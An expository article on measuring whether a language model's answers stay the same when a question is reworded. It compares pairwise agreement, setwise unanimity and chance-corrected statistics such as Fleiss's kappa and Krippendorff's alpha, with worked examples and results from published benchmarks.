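# Pairwise and setwise measures of a language model's consistency under rewording

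## Equivalence sets and what it means for a prediction to be stable

A language model's answer to a question sometimes changes when the question is reworded, even though its meaning has not changed. Consistency under rewording is the degree to which the model's answer stays the same. To measure it, researchers write several versions of each question, collect the model's answer to each version, and count how often the answers match.

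The two main measures of consistency are pairwise and setwise. A pairwise measure is the share of pairs of versions of a question that get the same answer. A setwise measure is the share of questions for which every version gets the same answer. The two can give very different figures for the same answers.

Such a figure is useful partly because users phrase the same question differently. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that phrasing varies with people's command of the language, cultural background and dialect, so a model that is sensitive to wording may serve some of them worse than others. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 people in the UK worked through medical scenarios, most of them with a chatbot. Two participants sent very similar messages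 describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. The messages were not exact paraphrases and the trial did not control for randomness in the replies, so wording may not fully explain the difference.

The other reason concerns benchmarks, the fixed lists of test questions by which developers compare models. A benchmark normally has one wording of each question. A right answer is then evidence only about that wording, as Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, argue. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, show how much can hang on it. The model Phi-4 solved 93.4% of their sample from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, in the original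 wording. It solved only 38.2% of them in the original wording and every rewritten version as well. (Some of the rewrites change more than the wording, so rewording alone probably does not account for the whole drop.)

Testing for sameness came to language processing from software engineering, where a "metamorphic" test checks how a program's outputs relate to each other when no one knows the right output. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea in a testing method called CheckList. Its invariance test alters an input in a way that should not change the prediction and counts a failure whenever the prediction changes, so the inputs need no labels. For example, swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline should not affect whether a classifier reads the tweet as positive or negative. Google's commercial classifier failed 20.8% of these tests.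 Rewording tests are the special case of invariance tests in which the meaning also stays the same. Swapping place names does change the meaning, because a tweet about Canada becomes, say, a tweet about Cuba.

Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, found little agreement on what "consistency" means and sorted its uses into three: giving the same answer to texts with the same meaning (semantic consistency), avoiding logical contradiction (logical consistency), and keeping to the facts (factual consistency). Pairwise and setwise measures under rewording belong to semantic consistency. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, found that standard definitions were still missing for robustness, a wider property that includes stability under rewording.

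### From one question to an equivalence set

An equivalence set is a group of inputs that differ in wording but ask the same thing, so that one answer should fit all of them. Each member of the group is a wording, and the original question counts as one. Here is an invented set of five, with the answers a model might give:

| Wording | Model's answer | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In what year did the Suez Canal open? | 1869 | A |
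| The Suez Canal opened in what year? | The Suez Canal opened in 1869. | A |
| Which year saw the opening of the Suez Canal? | It opened on 17 November 1869. | A |
| Name the year the Suez Canal opened. | 1869. | A |
| What is the year of the Suez Canal's opening? | 1859 | B |

Researchers produce such sets in several ways, the simplest of which is to write templates by hand. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced *ParaRel*, a collection of 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns for 38 kinds of fact. One pattern leaves a blank after "Homeland premiered on" and another after "Homeland originally aired on", and the same television network should fill both. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) uses ten wordings for each kind of fact, such as a person's place of birth. Templates are quick to check, because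 approving a pattern once covers every name that goes into it, but they only suit questions that come in a standard form.

For other questions, a person or a model has to rewrite each one separately. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, giving it a hint about sentence structure or tone each time. They then discarded any candidate that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, since near-copies test very little. They used GPT-4.1-mini again to check whether each remaining candidate was a request for exactly the same information, and a second model to check that each version implied the other. When people reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs, their judgements matched the automatic ones in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark, which is good but leaves a few pairs in every hundred in doubt.

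*From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) has the model under test write the alternative versions itself. The reasoning is that a model that produces a sentence as a paraphrase has in effect treated it as equivalent to the original, so a change of answer is harder to attribute to the researchers' idea of what the words mean.

The standard of equivalence varies across these projects. Faghih and colleagues require the same meaning. Srikanth and colleagues use a looser standard, the label-preserving paraphrase, which must keep the same right answer and fit the context and situation that the original describes. Thakur and colleagues ask whether a reader who never saw the original would still arrive at the same answer. Their rewrites include recasting a problem for an artist or a chef, and breaking one question into a string of smaller ones. Such rewrites can preserve the right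 answer to a mathematics problem while considerably changing the task of reading it. A low score on such a set therefore shows that the model is sensitive to presentation, but is weaker evidence of sensitivity to wording in the narrow sense.

### From answers to labels

The first four answers in the table are all different strings, so an exact text comparison would find no matches. The comparison therefore uses each answer's label, which is the category the answer belongs to. The label is the predicted class for a classifier, the option letter for a multiple-choice question, and a number in some standard form for arithmetic, so that 0.25 and 1/4 count as the same answer. In the Suez example, the label is the year, with A standing for 1869 and B for 1859.

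For some questions, good answers need not share a single label. Elazar and colleagues excluded facts with several right answers, such as which countries border Greece, when they measured consistency, because a model that answers Albania once and Bulgaria another time has not contradicted itself. They also note that a city and the country it lies in are compatible answers to a question about someone's birthplace, though two different cities are not. A careless labelling scheme would count Albania and Bulgaria, or a city and its country, as conflicting answers.

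The choice of how finely to label answers affects the result. Suppose the fourth answer in the example had been 1854. Labelling by year would give three different answers, but labelling as correct or incorrect would give only two, because 1854 and 1859 would both be incorrect and so count as agreeing. Faghih and colleagues scored their mathematics questions both ways for this reason, and found variation among the numerical answers of stronger models that the correct/incorrect labels did not reveal.

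Their results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how large the effect can be. The labels are "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". The small open model Qwen-3 1.7B got 1.1% of the questions right in the original wording, and 0.6% right when the most common label across all wordings counted as its answer. Yet the original wording's label differed from the most common label on 21.8% of questions. Correct answers can account for at most 1.7 of those percentage points (1.1 + 0.6). In the other 20 or so, one label must have been "incorrect" and the other "not attempted". If "not attempted" were counted as "incorrect", nearly all of this instability would disappear from the figures.

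Let N be the number of equivalence sets and n the number of wordings in each. Within one set, c_l is the number of wordings whose answer has label l, and p_l = c_l / n is their share. The counts add up to n and the shares add up to 1. In the Suez set, n = 5, c_A = 4 and c_B = 1, so p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2.

A set's split is how its answers divide among the labels, regardless of which labels they are. The Suez set has a 4-1 split. Five matching answers would be a 5-0 split, and the version with three different years would be 3-1-1. A pairwise measure scores the 4-1 set 0.6 because six of its ten pairs of wordings have matching labels. A setwise measure scores it 0 because the five labels are not all the same.

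Neither score shows why the odd answer differed. An answer can change because of the rewording, because of random sampling, or because the new words changed the meaning. Sampling matters because most systems choose their words partly by chance, so the same wording can get different answers. If the fifth wording had asked when the canal "got under way", 1859 would have been a correct answer to a different question, since digging began that year. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) distinguish two of these cases, using "repeatability" when they ask the identical question again and "reproducibility" when they reframe it.

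### Stable is not the same as right

A model's prediction is stable over an equivalence set if the model gives the same label for every wording in the set, so that p_l = 1 for some label l. The label does not have to be correct. A model that answered 1859 to all five wordings in the example would be stable, even though every answer would be wrong. Similarly, if the canal had opened in 1859, the split in the example would still be 4-1 and both scores would be unchanged, but the model would have one right answer instead of four.

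A model can be consistent without being accurate. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact, whatever the particular question, so it is 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate. Of the real models they tested for consistency, BERT-large scored highest, at 61.1%, and its accuracy was 48.1%. Anyone choosing on consistency alone would pick the baseline, even though it is less accurate. Ohmer and colleagues give the example of a question whose answer is Rabat. A model that answers Marrakesh in English and Marrakesch in German is wrong but consistent, because both words name the same city.

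Accuracy is a poor guide to stability. Jang and colleagues give an example with ten test items and an altered version of each. The model gets eight of the original items right and eight of the altered ones, so its accuracy is 80% both times. But the two errors fall on different items in the two lists, and four of the ten answers have changed.

Srikanth and colleagues extend the point to sets of five wordings, with patterns of answers that are all 80% accurate. A model might get every wording right for four problems out of five and every wording wrong for the fifth. Every set is then stable, and the errors look like gaps in knowledge or reasoning. Or the model might get four wordings right and one wrong in every set, as in the Suez example. No set is then stable, and the model can evidently solve every problem in some wording. Most real models fall between these two extremes. An ordinary benchmark,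 which uses one wording from each set, would on average give a score of 80% for any of these patterns.

If each question has only one correct label, a model that is right on every wording is also stable. Stability is therefore a separate question from accuracy only where a model makes mistakes, and there is some evidence that mistakes are becoming more consistent. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined errors that recur when a model answers the same question repeatedly. Across two families of models, with sizes from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, it reports that errors that vary from one attempt to the next became much rarer as the models grew, while errors that stay the same held roughly level or rose slightly.

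Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found something similar by switching step-by-step reasoning on and off in the same model and measuring the chance that two independently drawn wrong answers to a problem would be the same. That chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured a different kind of consistency (whether a model's judgement of its own output fits the instructions it had followed) and found that the more consistent models repeated more clinical mistakes.

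None of these three studies varied the wording in the sense used here, so they are only indirect evidence about equivalence sets. But if a model's wrong answers converge on the same answer across wordings, as they do across repeated attempts, its agreement scores will rise even if it answers no more questions correctly.

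## Pairwise agreement: how often two wordings get the same answer

The pairwise agreement of an equivalence set is the share of its pairs of wordings whose answers have the same label. A set of n wordings has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If c_l wordings share a label, they form c_l(c_l − 1)/2 matching pairs among themselves. The halves cancel, which leaves

A = Σ c_l(c_l − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where Σ means adding up over all the labels in the set. For the Suez set, with its 4-1 split, A = (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. Five identical answers score 1, a 3-2 split scores 0.4, and five different answers score 0. The figure for a whole test is the average of A over its equivalence sets.

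If two people ask the model the same question in different words, A is the chance that they get the same answer. Strictly, this is true only if people are equally likely to use each wording in the set, which is a large assumption when another model wrote the paraphrases. But A is a natural measure for a system that many people use, and computing it does not require knowing the right answer.

A falls by unequal amounts as more answers differ. In a set of five, the first odd answer lowers A by 0.4, because it belongs to four of the ten pairs. A second odd answer lowers it by another 0.2 if it matches the first and 0.3 if it doesn't. The lowest possible A also depends on the number of possible labels. If the only labels are "yes" and "no", the most even split of five answers is 3-2, so A cannot fall below 0.4. A score of 0.5 is close to the worst possible on such a test, but not on a test where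 the answer could be any number.

### Three similar formulas

Papers use similar names for different calculations. Kumar and Mishra list a "consistency rate", a "response consistency" and a "consistency score" within a few lines of each other, and it is unclear from the names which answers each measure compares. Besides all-pairs agreement, two formulas are common. The table gives all three for sets of five.

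| Split | All pairs | Original against each paraphrase | Σ p_l² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4-1 | 0.6 | 0.75 or 0 | 0.68 |
| 3-2 | 0.4 | 0.5 or 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 1-1-1-1-1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Original-anchored agreement compares the original wording with each paraphrase, but not the paraphrases with each other. For a 4-1 split, it is 0.75 if the original is one of the four, since three of the four paraphrases match it, and 0 if the original is the odd one out. Averaged over all five possible choices of original, it is (4 × 0.75 + 0)/5 = 0.6, the same as all-pairs agreement. So over many questions the two measures should be about the same, provided the original is as likely as any paraphrase to be the odd one out.

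In a benchmark, the original wording may differ from the others because someone edited it with care and the model may have seen it in training. If the model's answer to the original nearly always matches its majority answer, original-anchored agreement will be higher than all-pairs agreement. If the model treats the original differently from every other wording, it will be lower. Original-anchored agreement is better for checking whether a published benchmark result carries over to other wordings. All-pairs agreement is better for estimating how often two users who have never seen the benchmark would get the same answer.

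The "mismatch rate" that Faghih and colleagues use is related to the anchored measure. It is the share of questions where the original's label differs from the most common label in the set. On GSM8K it ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4.1-mini to 22.3% for Mistral 7B. The rate can be low even when the paraphrases disagree a lot, because a 3-2 set with the original among the three counts as no mismatch, just as a 5-0 set does.

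The remaining formula is Σ p_l², the sum of the squared label shares. It is the chance of a match when someone draws a wording at random, puts it back, and draws again. The trouble is that the same wording can come up twice, and it always matches itself. Out of the n² possible draws, n² − Σ c_l² give different labels. All-pairs disagreement has the same numerator but divides by n(n − 1), because it leaves out the n draws that pair a wording with itself. Hence

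1 − Σ p_l² = ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − A).

For the Suez set, this gives a disagreement of 0.32, compared with the all-pairs figure of 0.4. It understates disagreement by a fifth with five wordings and by half with two.

Faghih and colleagues report 1 − Σ p_l² as the "IID-mismatch rate", which they describe as the chance that two independently sampled paraphrases get different labels. That is correct if both draws may land on the same paraphrase, but the rate can mislead when sets differ in size, because it equals all-pairs disagreement multiplied by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of wordings. When they tightened their check on whether paraphrases of GSM8K questions were equivalent, the average number of paraphrases per question fell from 8.44 to 4.37. Counting the original as one more wording, the factor falls from about 0.89 to 0.81, so a model whose behaviour had not changed would show about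 9% less disagreement on the stricter set. Adding more wordings of the same kind makes all-pairs agreement less variable but does not change its average.

### Sets of different sizes

If every set has the same number of wordings, averaging A over the sets gives the same result as pooling all the pairs in the test and computing the share that match. If the sets differ in size, the two results can differ widely. For example, a set of two wordings that agree scores 1, and a set of ten wordings split 5-5 between two answers scores 0.44 (20 matching pairs out of 45), so the average is 0.72. Pooling gives 21 matching pairs out of 46, or 0.46, because 45 of the 46 pairs come from the larger set.

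In *ParaRel*, a collection of fill-in-the-blank patterns by Elazar and colleagues, some kinds of fact have only two patterns and others have up to 20. If all pairs of patterns were pooled, a fact with 20 patterns would count 190 times as much as a fact with two. Elazar and colleagues instead calculated a score for each kind of fact and averaged those scores. They report that a micro average, which does not give each kind equal weight, was similar.

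When researchers filter paraphrases automatically, the questions that are hard to paraphrase end up with the smallest sets, so a figure pooled over all pairs leans towards the questions that are easy to paraphrase. Averaging the sets' scores avoids this, but it gives a set of two, which can only score 0 or 1, the same weight as a set of ten. A paper that reports one number for sets of varying size needs to state which average it used.

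### From ParaRel to SCORE

Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, credit Elazar and colleagues with first formalising this kind of analysis for language models, and write their score out as the all-pairs formula. (They then swap exact matching for a similarity score, so that it also works on free text.)

*ParaRel* measured consistency on the 31 kinds of fact that have one right answer. To keep models from filling a blank with a word like "TV", Elazar and colleagues limited them to answers that were right for some fact of the same kind. This makes agreement easier, so the scores, if anything, overstate the models' consistency. BERT-large scored highest, giving two wordings the same answer 61.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for RoBERTa-large and 49.8% for the smallest ALBERT model.

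Agreement varied widely around these averages. For BERT-large, it was 92% on capital cities and 44% on who owns what. It was also higher on facts that the model got right with at least one pattern (65.2%) than on facts that it never got right (48.1%). When two patterns had the same grammatical structure and key words and differed only in things like tense and word order, agreement rose to 78.7%, so about one pair in five still conflicted.

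*BECEL*, the 2022 benchmark by Jang and colleagues, pairs each original with one paraphrase. With n = 2 there is only one pair, so all-pairs and original-anchored agreement are the same, and each item scores 0 or 1. The paraphrases came from Quillbot, an online rewriting tool. Three crowd workers rated each paraphrase's similarity to the original from 1 to 5, and only those averaging at least 4 went into the test. Jang and colleagues then trained 14 models five times on each of seven language tasks and reported the share of items on which the prediction changed.

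Between 1.7% and 3.5% of predictions changed when models sorted news stories by topic, compared with 6.8% to 23.3% when they answered yes-no questions about a passage. Jang and colleagues suspect that topics are easy because the label depends on particular words, such as names, which a paraphrase tends to keep. If so, the high agreement on news stories is little evidence that the models recognize when two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models were not always more consistent. On the yes-no questions, the larger GPT-2 changed its answer on 23.3% of items and the smaller one on 12.8%.

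Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, include the all-pairs formula in a general test suite and call it the consistency rate. They apply it to nine open models from 2024, giving each model every question with ten different prompts, which makes 45 pairs per question. The tests are AGIEval (2,340 exam questions with up to five options), MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions with up to ten options) and MATH (5,000 competition problems with no options). For MATH, they used algebra software to check whether two answers were equivalent. The table shows eight of the models on two of the tests. It leaves out Qwen-2 72B because that model's published mean accuracy on MATH is higher than its published maximum.

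| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro agreement | MATH accuracy | MATH agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 72.8 | 79.8 | 71.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 65.7 | 72.0 | 66.3 | 64.6 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 63.6 | 70.2 | 70.9 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | 59.1 | 70.8 | 51.8 | 50.1 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 49.4 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 44.4 | 47.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.6 | 58.3 |
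| Mistral Nemo 12B | 41.0 | 46.7 | 40.7 | 36.9 |

More accurate models tend to have higher pairwise agreement, but not always. The two Llama 70B models differ by 6.6 points in accuracy on MMLU-Pro but have almost the same agreement.

Agreement is higher than accuracy for every model on MMLU-Pro, and lower for all but one on MATH, probably because of how often wrong answers match. For two prompts picked at random, agreement is the chance that both answers are right, plus the chance that both are wrong in the same way. Accuracy is the chance that both are right, plus half the chance that exactly one is. So agreement exceeds accuracy when the chance of two identical wrong answers is greater than half the chance that exactly one answer is right. Two wrong answers will often match on MMLU-Pro, where there are ten letters to choose from, but mostly won't on MATH, where the answer can be any number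 or formula. Nalbandyan and colleagues likewise attribute the low figures on MATH partly to models having to produce a whole answer instead of a letter. A difference in a model's agreement between the two tests therefore reflects the answer format as well as the model.

A more basic reservation about *SCORE* as a test of rewording is that it varies the instructions around the question, not the question itself. Some of the ten prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning, and the question may come at the start, middle or end. One prompt for the multiple-choice tests, which asks for only a single letter in reply, sharply lowered every model's accuracy. A user might phrase a request in any of these ways, but some of them change how the model does the task, and a drop in agreement may come from that.

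### What an average over pairs hides

Two models with the same pairwise agreement can be inconsistent in different ways. Suppose a test has 100 questions with five wordings each. A model has an agreement of 0.6 if, on every question, it gives the same answer to four wordings and a different answer to the fifth. It also has an agreement of 0.6 if it gives five identical answers on 60 questions and five different answers on the other 40. The first model has a small problem on every question, while the second has a large problem on only 40, so a developer could look for what those 40 have in common.

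Nalbandyan and colleagues report some of the variation in agreement between problems. Mistral Large averaged 69.7% agreement on MATH, but at least eight of its ten answers were equivalent on only 60% of the problems.

Disagreement can also come mostly from one wording. If every question has a 4-1 split, the odd answer might always come from the same badly written template, or from each of the five in turn. A is 0.6 in both cases, but calculating the agreement of each pair of templates separately, across all the questions, shows the difference. With one bad template, six of the ten pairs always agree and four never do. If the odd answer rotates evenly, all ten pairs have an agreement of 0.6. The single-letter prompt in *SCORE* is a likely example of a bad template. It is in 9 of the 45 pairs, so it alone could lower a model's agreement by up to 20 points.

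Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, and the prompt then works as a measuring instrument. For *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for each of two tasks and ran them on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Liu reported both the mean agreement over all pairs of prompts and the standard deviation across pairs. When GPT-4o mini sorted 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, the mean agreement was about 0.71, the standard deviation was above 0.1, and some prompts were much worse than others.

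The other task was to rate 1,200 political statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness. Accuracy was only about 30% when only the exact grade counted. Agreement between pairs of prompts ranged from 0.46 to 0.71, so even the best-matched pair gave different grades to 29% of the statements. The standard deviation of this agreement was 0.05 for one model and 0.06 for the other. Liu concludes that the models had become "stubborn", giving the same wrong answer whatever the prompt. The low standard deviation does not support this, because it shows only that agreement was similar from pair to pair, while stability is measured by the mean.

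### Correcting for chance

Pairwise agreement can be high even when a model ignores the question. A model that answers "yes" to everything scores 1, and so does the baseline from Elazar and colleagues that always gives the most common answer.

Training a model for consistency can make it less accurate. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base further, on three kinds of fact, to make matching predictions across patterns. When they combined this with BERT's usual training objective of filling in missing words, agreement on 25 other kinds of fact rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and accuracy rose slightly. When they dropped that objective, agreement rose to 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%, below the constant baseline of 24.4%. They attribute the drop to the model forgetting what it had learned.

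Statisticians faced a similar problem with human raters, who can agree often just because one category is very common. Their remedy was to compare the observed agreement with what the overall label frequencies would produce by chance. Let q_l be the share of label l among all the answers in the test. If someone shuffled the answers among the questions, two answers to the same question would then match with a probability of about P_e = Σ q_l². Fleiss's kappa, which Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, rescales the average agreement Ā accordingly:

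κ = (Ā − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

To compute kappa, we treat each wording as a rater. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the answers were shuffled across questions. It is 1 when the wordings always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would after shuffling.

For example, suppose a model answers yes-no questions with a raw agreement of 0.90. If "yes" and "no" are equally common among its answers, P_e = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and κ = 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. If 90% of its answers are "yes", P_e = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and κ = 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. The answers differ on 10% of pairs in both cases, but shuffling them would produce 50% disagreement in the balanced case and only 18% in the skewed one. For the model that always answers "yes", both Ā and P_e are 1, so kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. This seems right, since answers that never vary give no evidence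 on whether they depend on the question.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement. It differs from Fleiss's kappa in that its expected disagreement leaves out pairings of an answer with itself, the same correction that separates A from Σ p_l². With M answers in total and sets of equal size, α = κ + (1 − κ)/M, so for a test with 500 answers the difference is negligible. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2011) describes 0 as the value when observers cannot tell the units apart or when they assign values at random. For a language model, 0 means that the answer to one wording predicts the answer to another wording no better than the answer to an unrelated question would.

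Alpha is the more practical of the two when answers are missing or sets differ in size. It weights each set by its number of answers, which falls between averaging over sets and pooling pairs. It can also give partial credit for near misses on a numerical scale. Partial credit is hard to interpret without chance correction. Liu also scored the truthfulness ratings with partial credit but no chance correction, and the standard deviation between pairs of prompts dropped to 0.02. But if the six grades are evenly spaced, two grades picked at random score 0.61 on average with partial credit, against 0.17 with exact matching. Partial-credit scores therefore have much less room to vary, so part of the drop comes from the scoring.

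Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, calculate alpha with reworded prompts as the raters. They tested GPT-3.5 on twelve labelling tasks from political science, using ten rewordings at each of 25 settings of a paraphrasing program, from close copies to nearly garbled text. As a rule of thumb, they count 0.8 as good, which is the convention for human coders. On several tasks, including labelling the tone of news articles and attitudes to Donald Trump, alpha fell below 0.8 or varied widely even with fairly close rewordings. When the model sorted survey answers about the country's most important issue, most of the instability came from replies in the wrong format, and alpha rose sharply once Barrie and colleagues removed them. Removing such replies hardly helped when the model had to guess people's votes from profiles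 that left out party and ideology, and they conclude that the task itself was the problem.

Chance correction also makes tests with different numbers of options easier to compare. In *SCORE*, Yi-1.5's agreement was 66.4% on AGIEval and 53.3% on MMLU-Pro. Nalbandyan and colleagues suggest that MMLU-Pro scores lower because it is harder and has more options. If the model used all the options about equally often, chance agreement would be roughly 0.2 with five options and 0.1 with ten. The corrected figures would be 0.58 and 0.48, which shrinks the gap from 13 points to 10. On this rough estimate, the number of options explains about a quarter of the original gap.

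### Is it fair to penalise skewed answers?

The main objection to kappa is that a model's score depends on the mix of right answers in the test. If "yes" is the right answer to 90% of the questions, a good model has to say "yes" most of the time, and this lowers its kappa. AgreeStat, which publishes on agreement statistics, traces the discussion of this "kappa paradox" back at least to Feinstein and Cicchetti in 1990. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example using the version of kappa for two raters. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%), but 52 of those agreements were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. If the 53 agreements had been split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa would have been 0.77.

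But the rarer answer really is less reliable in the skewed case, and raw agreement doesn't show this. If the model with a raw agreement of 0.90 answers "no" half the time, a user who gets a "no" can be 90% sure that another wording would also have produced a "no". If it answers "no" only a tenth of the time, the figure is 50%. (A tenth of all pairs are mixed, so 5% of pairs have a "no" first and a "yes" second, which is half of all pairs with a "no" first.) When "no" means "this can't wait until morning", that unreliability matters, and the skewed model's kappa of 0.44 reflects it better than its raw agreement of 0.90.

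This reply is convincing if the rare answer matters and there are enough cases of it. With very few cases, kappa becomes erratic. If a model answers 100 questions in five wordings each and gives 499 "yes" answers and one "no", its raw agreement is 0.996 and its kappa is −0.002. If all 500 answers were "yes", kappa would be undefined. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* likewise reports a negative kappa where observed agreement was high and all in one category.

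Kappa also cannot identify the source of the skew, because it does not use the correct answers. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives two possible sources. One outcome may really be much more common, or a rater may tend to choose it. For language models, the first case is an accurate model on a test where most questions have the same correct answer, and the second is a model biased towards "yes". The two models can have the same raw agreement and the same kappa. Comparing how often the model gives each label with how often that label is the correct answer would distinguish them.

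Some statisticians would change the chance term instead. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* reports Kilem Gwet's objection that kappa's expected agreement is supposed to describe chance but is calculated from all the ratings, including those that had nothing to do with chance. Gwet's alternative, AC1, assumes less chance agreement when labels are skewed. With two labels its chance term is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of either label, so the model with 90% "yes" answers gets (0.90 − 0.18)/0.82 = 0.88 where kappa gave it 0.44. AC1 thus removes the penalty for a skewed test, but it also gives up the protection against constant answers, because the model that always says "yes" has a chance term of 0 and a perfect AC1 of 1.

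For yes-no questions, it is simpler to report raw agreement along with how often each label occurs and how likely each label is to stay the same when the wording changes. In the skewed example, that likelihood is 94% for "yes" and 50% for "no". A model that always gives the same answer is then easy to spot, because the other label never occurs.

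## Setwise agreement: whether every wording gets the same answer

The setwise agreement of a test is the share of its equivalence sets in which every wording gets the same label. A set cannot earn partial credit. If U_i is the score of set i, then

U_i = 1 if p_l = 1 for some label l, and U_i = 0 otherwise,

S = (U_1 + U_2 + … + U_N) / N.

The Suez set, with its 4-1 split, therefore scores 0. (The all-correct rate is the stricter measure that also requires the shared answer to be right.)

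Some papers give the complement, 1 − S, which is the share of sets with at least two different labels. Faghih and colleagues call it the "non-determinism rate". The name is confusing because they switched off random sampling, so only the wording varied. For GPT-4.1, the rate was 29.7% on SimpleQA and 15.1% on GSM8K. The highest rate was 47.6%, for the smallest Qwen-3 model on GSM8K.

This rate can be much higher than the mismatch rate between the original and majority labels. For GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, the two rates were 15.9% and 2.7%. So on at least 13% of the problems, the original wording got the majority label but some other wording did not.

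A paper also needs to state whether the set includes the original wording. On SimpleQA, the smallest Qwen-3 model had a non-determinism rate of 8.2% and a mismatch rate of 9.1%. If the set included the original, every mismatch would put two labels in the set, so the non-determinism rate could not be lower than the mismatch rate. Faghih and colleagues apparently counted labels only among the paraphrases.

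### When one wording is enough to do harm

Setwise agreement measures how often every tested wording of a question gets the same answer. This is useful when someone can choose the wording, because a person who wants a particular answer can keep rephrasing the question until one wording produces it.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of model and prompt can affect conclusions in social science. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published studies, with five to seven prompts per task, and then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They report the "risk", which is the chance that a randomly chosen combination of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion, and the "feasibility", which is the share of hypotheses for which at least one combination leads to one.

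Where the human labels showed no significant effect, a given model found a false one 26 to 33% of the time on average, which is the risk for a researcher who picks a prompt in good faith. For 94.4% of these hypotheses, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false effect, so a researcher could find one by trying them all and reporting the most convenient result. Like 1 − S, feasibility depends on the worst case, but it compares each conclusion with the correct one and lets the model vary along with the prompt.

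Setwise agreement is also useful when a single deviation could be harmful. Faghih and colleagues argue that many high-stakes uses need answers that do not change with the phrasing, though variety may be welcome in creative writing. A system could ask the model each question in several wordings, act only if all the answers match, and otherwise pass the case to a person. Setwise agreement is then the share of cases that the system would handle alone.

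*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) tested a rule of this kind on 120 problems about volumes, lengths and distances, with three versions of each. With two hand-written paraphrases that kept every number and unit, 15 of 1,200 results across five systems were not unanimous. When the alternative versions instead rewrote the quantities, for example as fractions or in other units, 122 were not unanimous. Setwise agreement was therefore about 0.99 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. Every unanimous answer was correct, but the systems got nearly all of these problems right anyway, so the result is weak evidence about whether unanimity is a reliable sign of correctness on hard questions.

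Unanimity also covers only the wordings tested. Suppose one in eight of the ways people phrase a question would change the model's answer. Five wordings picked at random would still all get the same answer about half the time (0.875⁵ = 0.51). The question would then correctly score 1, but a user could still easily get a different answer.

### Larger sets get lower scores

Adding a wording to a set can change the set's score from 1 to 0 but not from 0 to 1, so setwise agreement can only fall or stay the same as the sets grow.

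Suppose each wording independently gets the model's usual answer with probability r, and otherwise gets one particular other answer. The n answers all match if every wording gets the usual answer or every wording gets the other one, so the expected score is rⁿ + (1 − r)ⁿ. The table shows how the expected score changes with n for two models, along with their pairwise agreement, whose expected value doesn't depend on n.

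| Chance of the usual answer | Pairwise, any n | Setwise, n = 5 | Setwise, n = 10 | Setwise, n = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.97 | 0.942 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The first model's score falls by more than half when the set grows from 5 to 20 wordings, although the model has not changed. Comparing scores from sets of different sizes can also reverse the models' ranking. The second model is more stable, but it scores 0.54 with 20 wordings, while the first scores 0.77 with 5.

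No formula converts a setwise score for 20 wordings into a score for five, because how much the score falls as wordings are added depends on how the instability is spread over the questions. Suppose a model never changes its answer on 80% of questions and in effect flips a coin on the rest. Its pairwise agreement is 0.90, almost the same as that of the first model in the table. Its expected setwise agreement is 0.81 with five wordings and 0.80 with 10 or 20, since five wordings are enough to reveal nearly all the unstable questions. Real tests are likely to fall between this pattern and the first model's.

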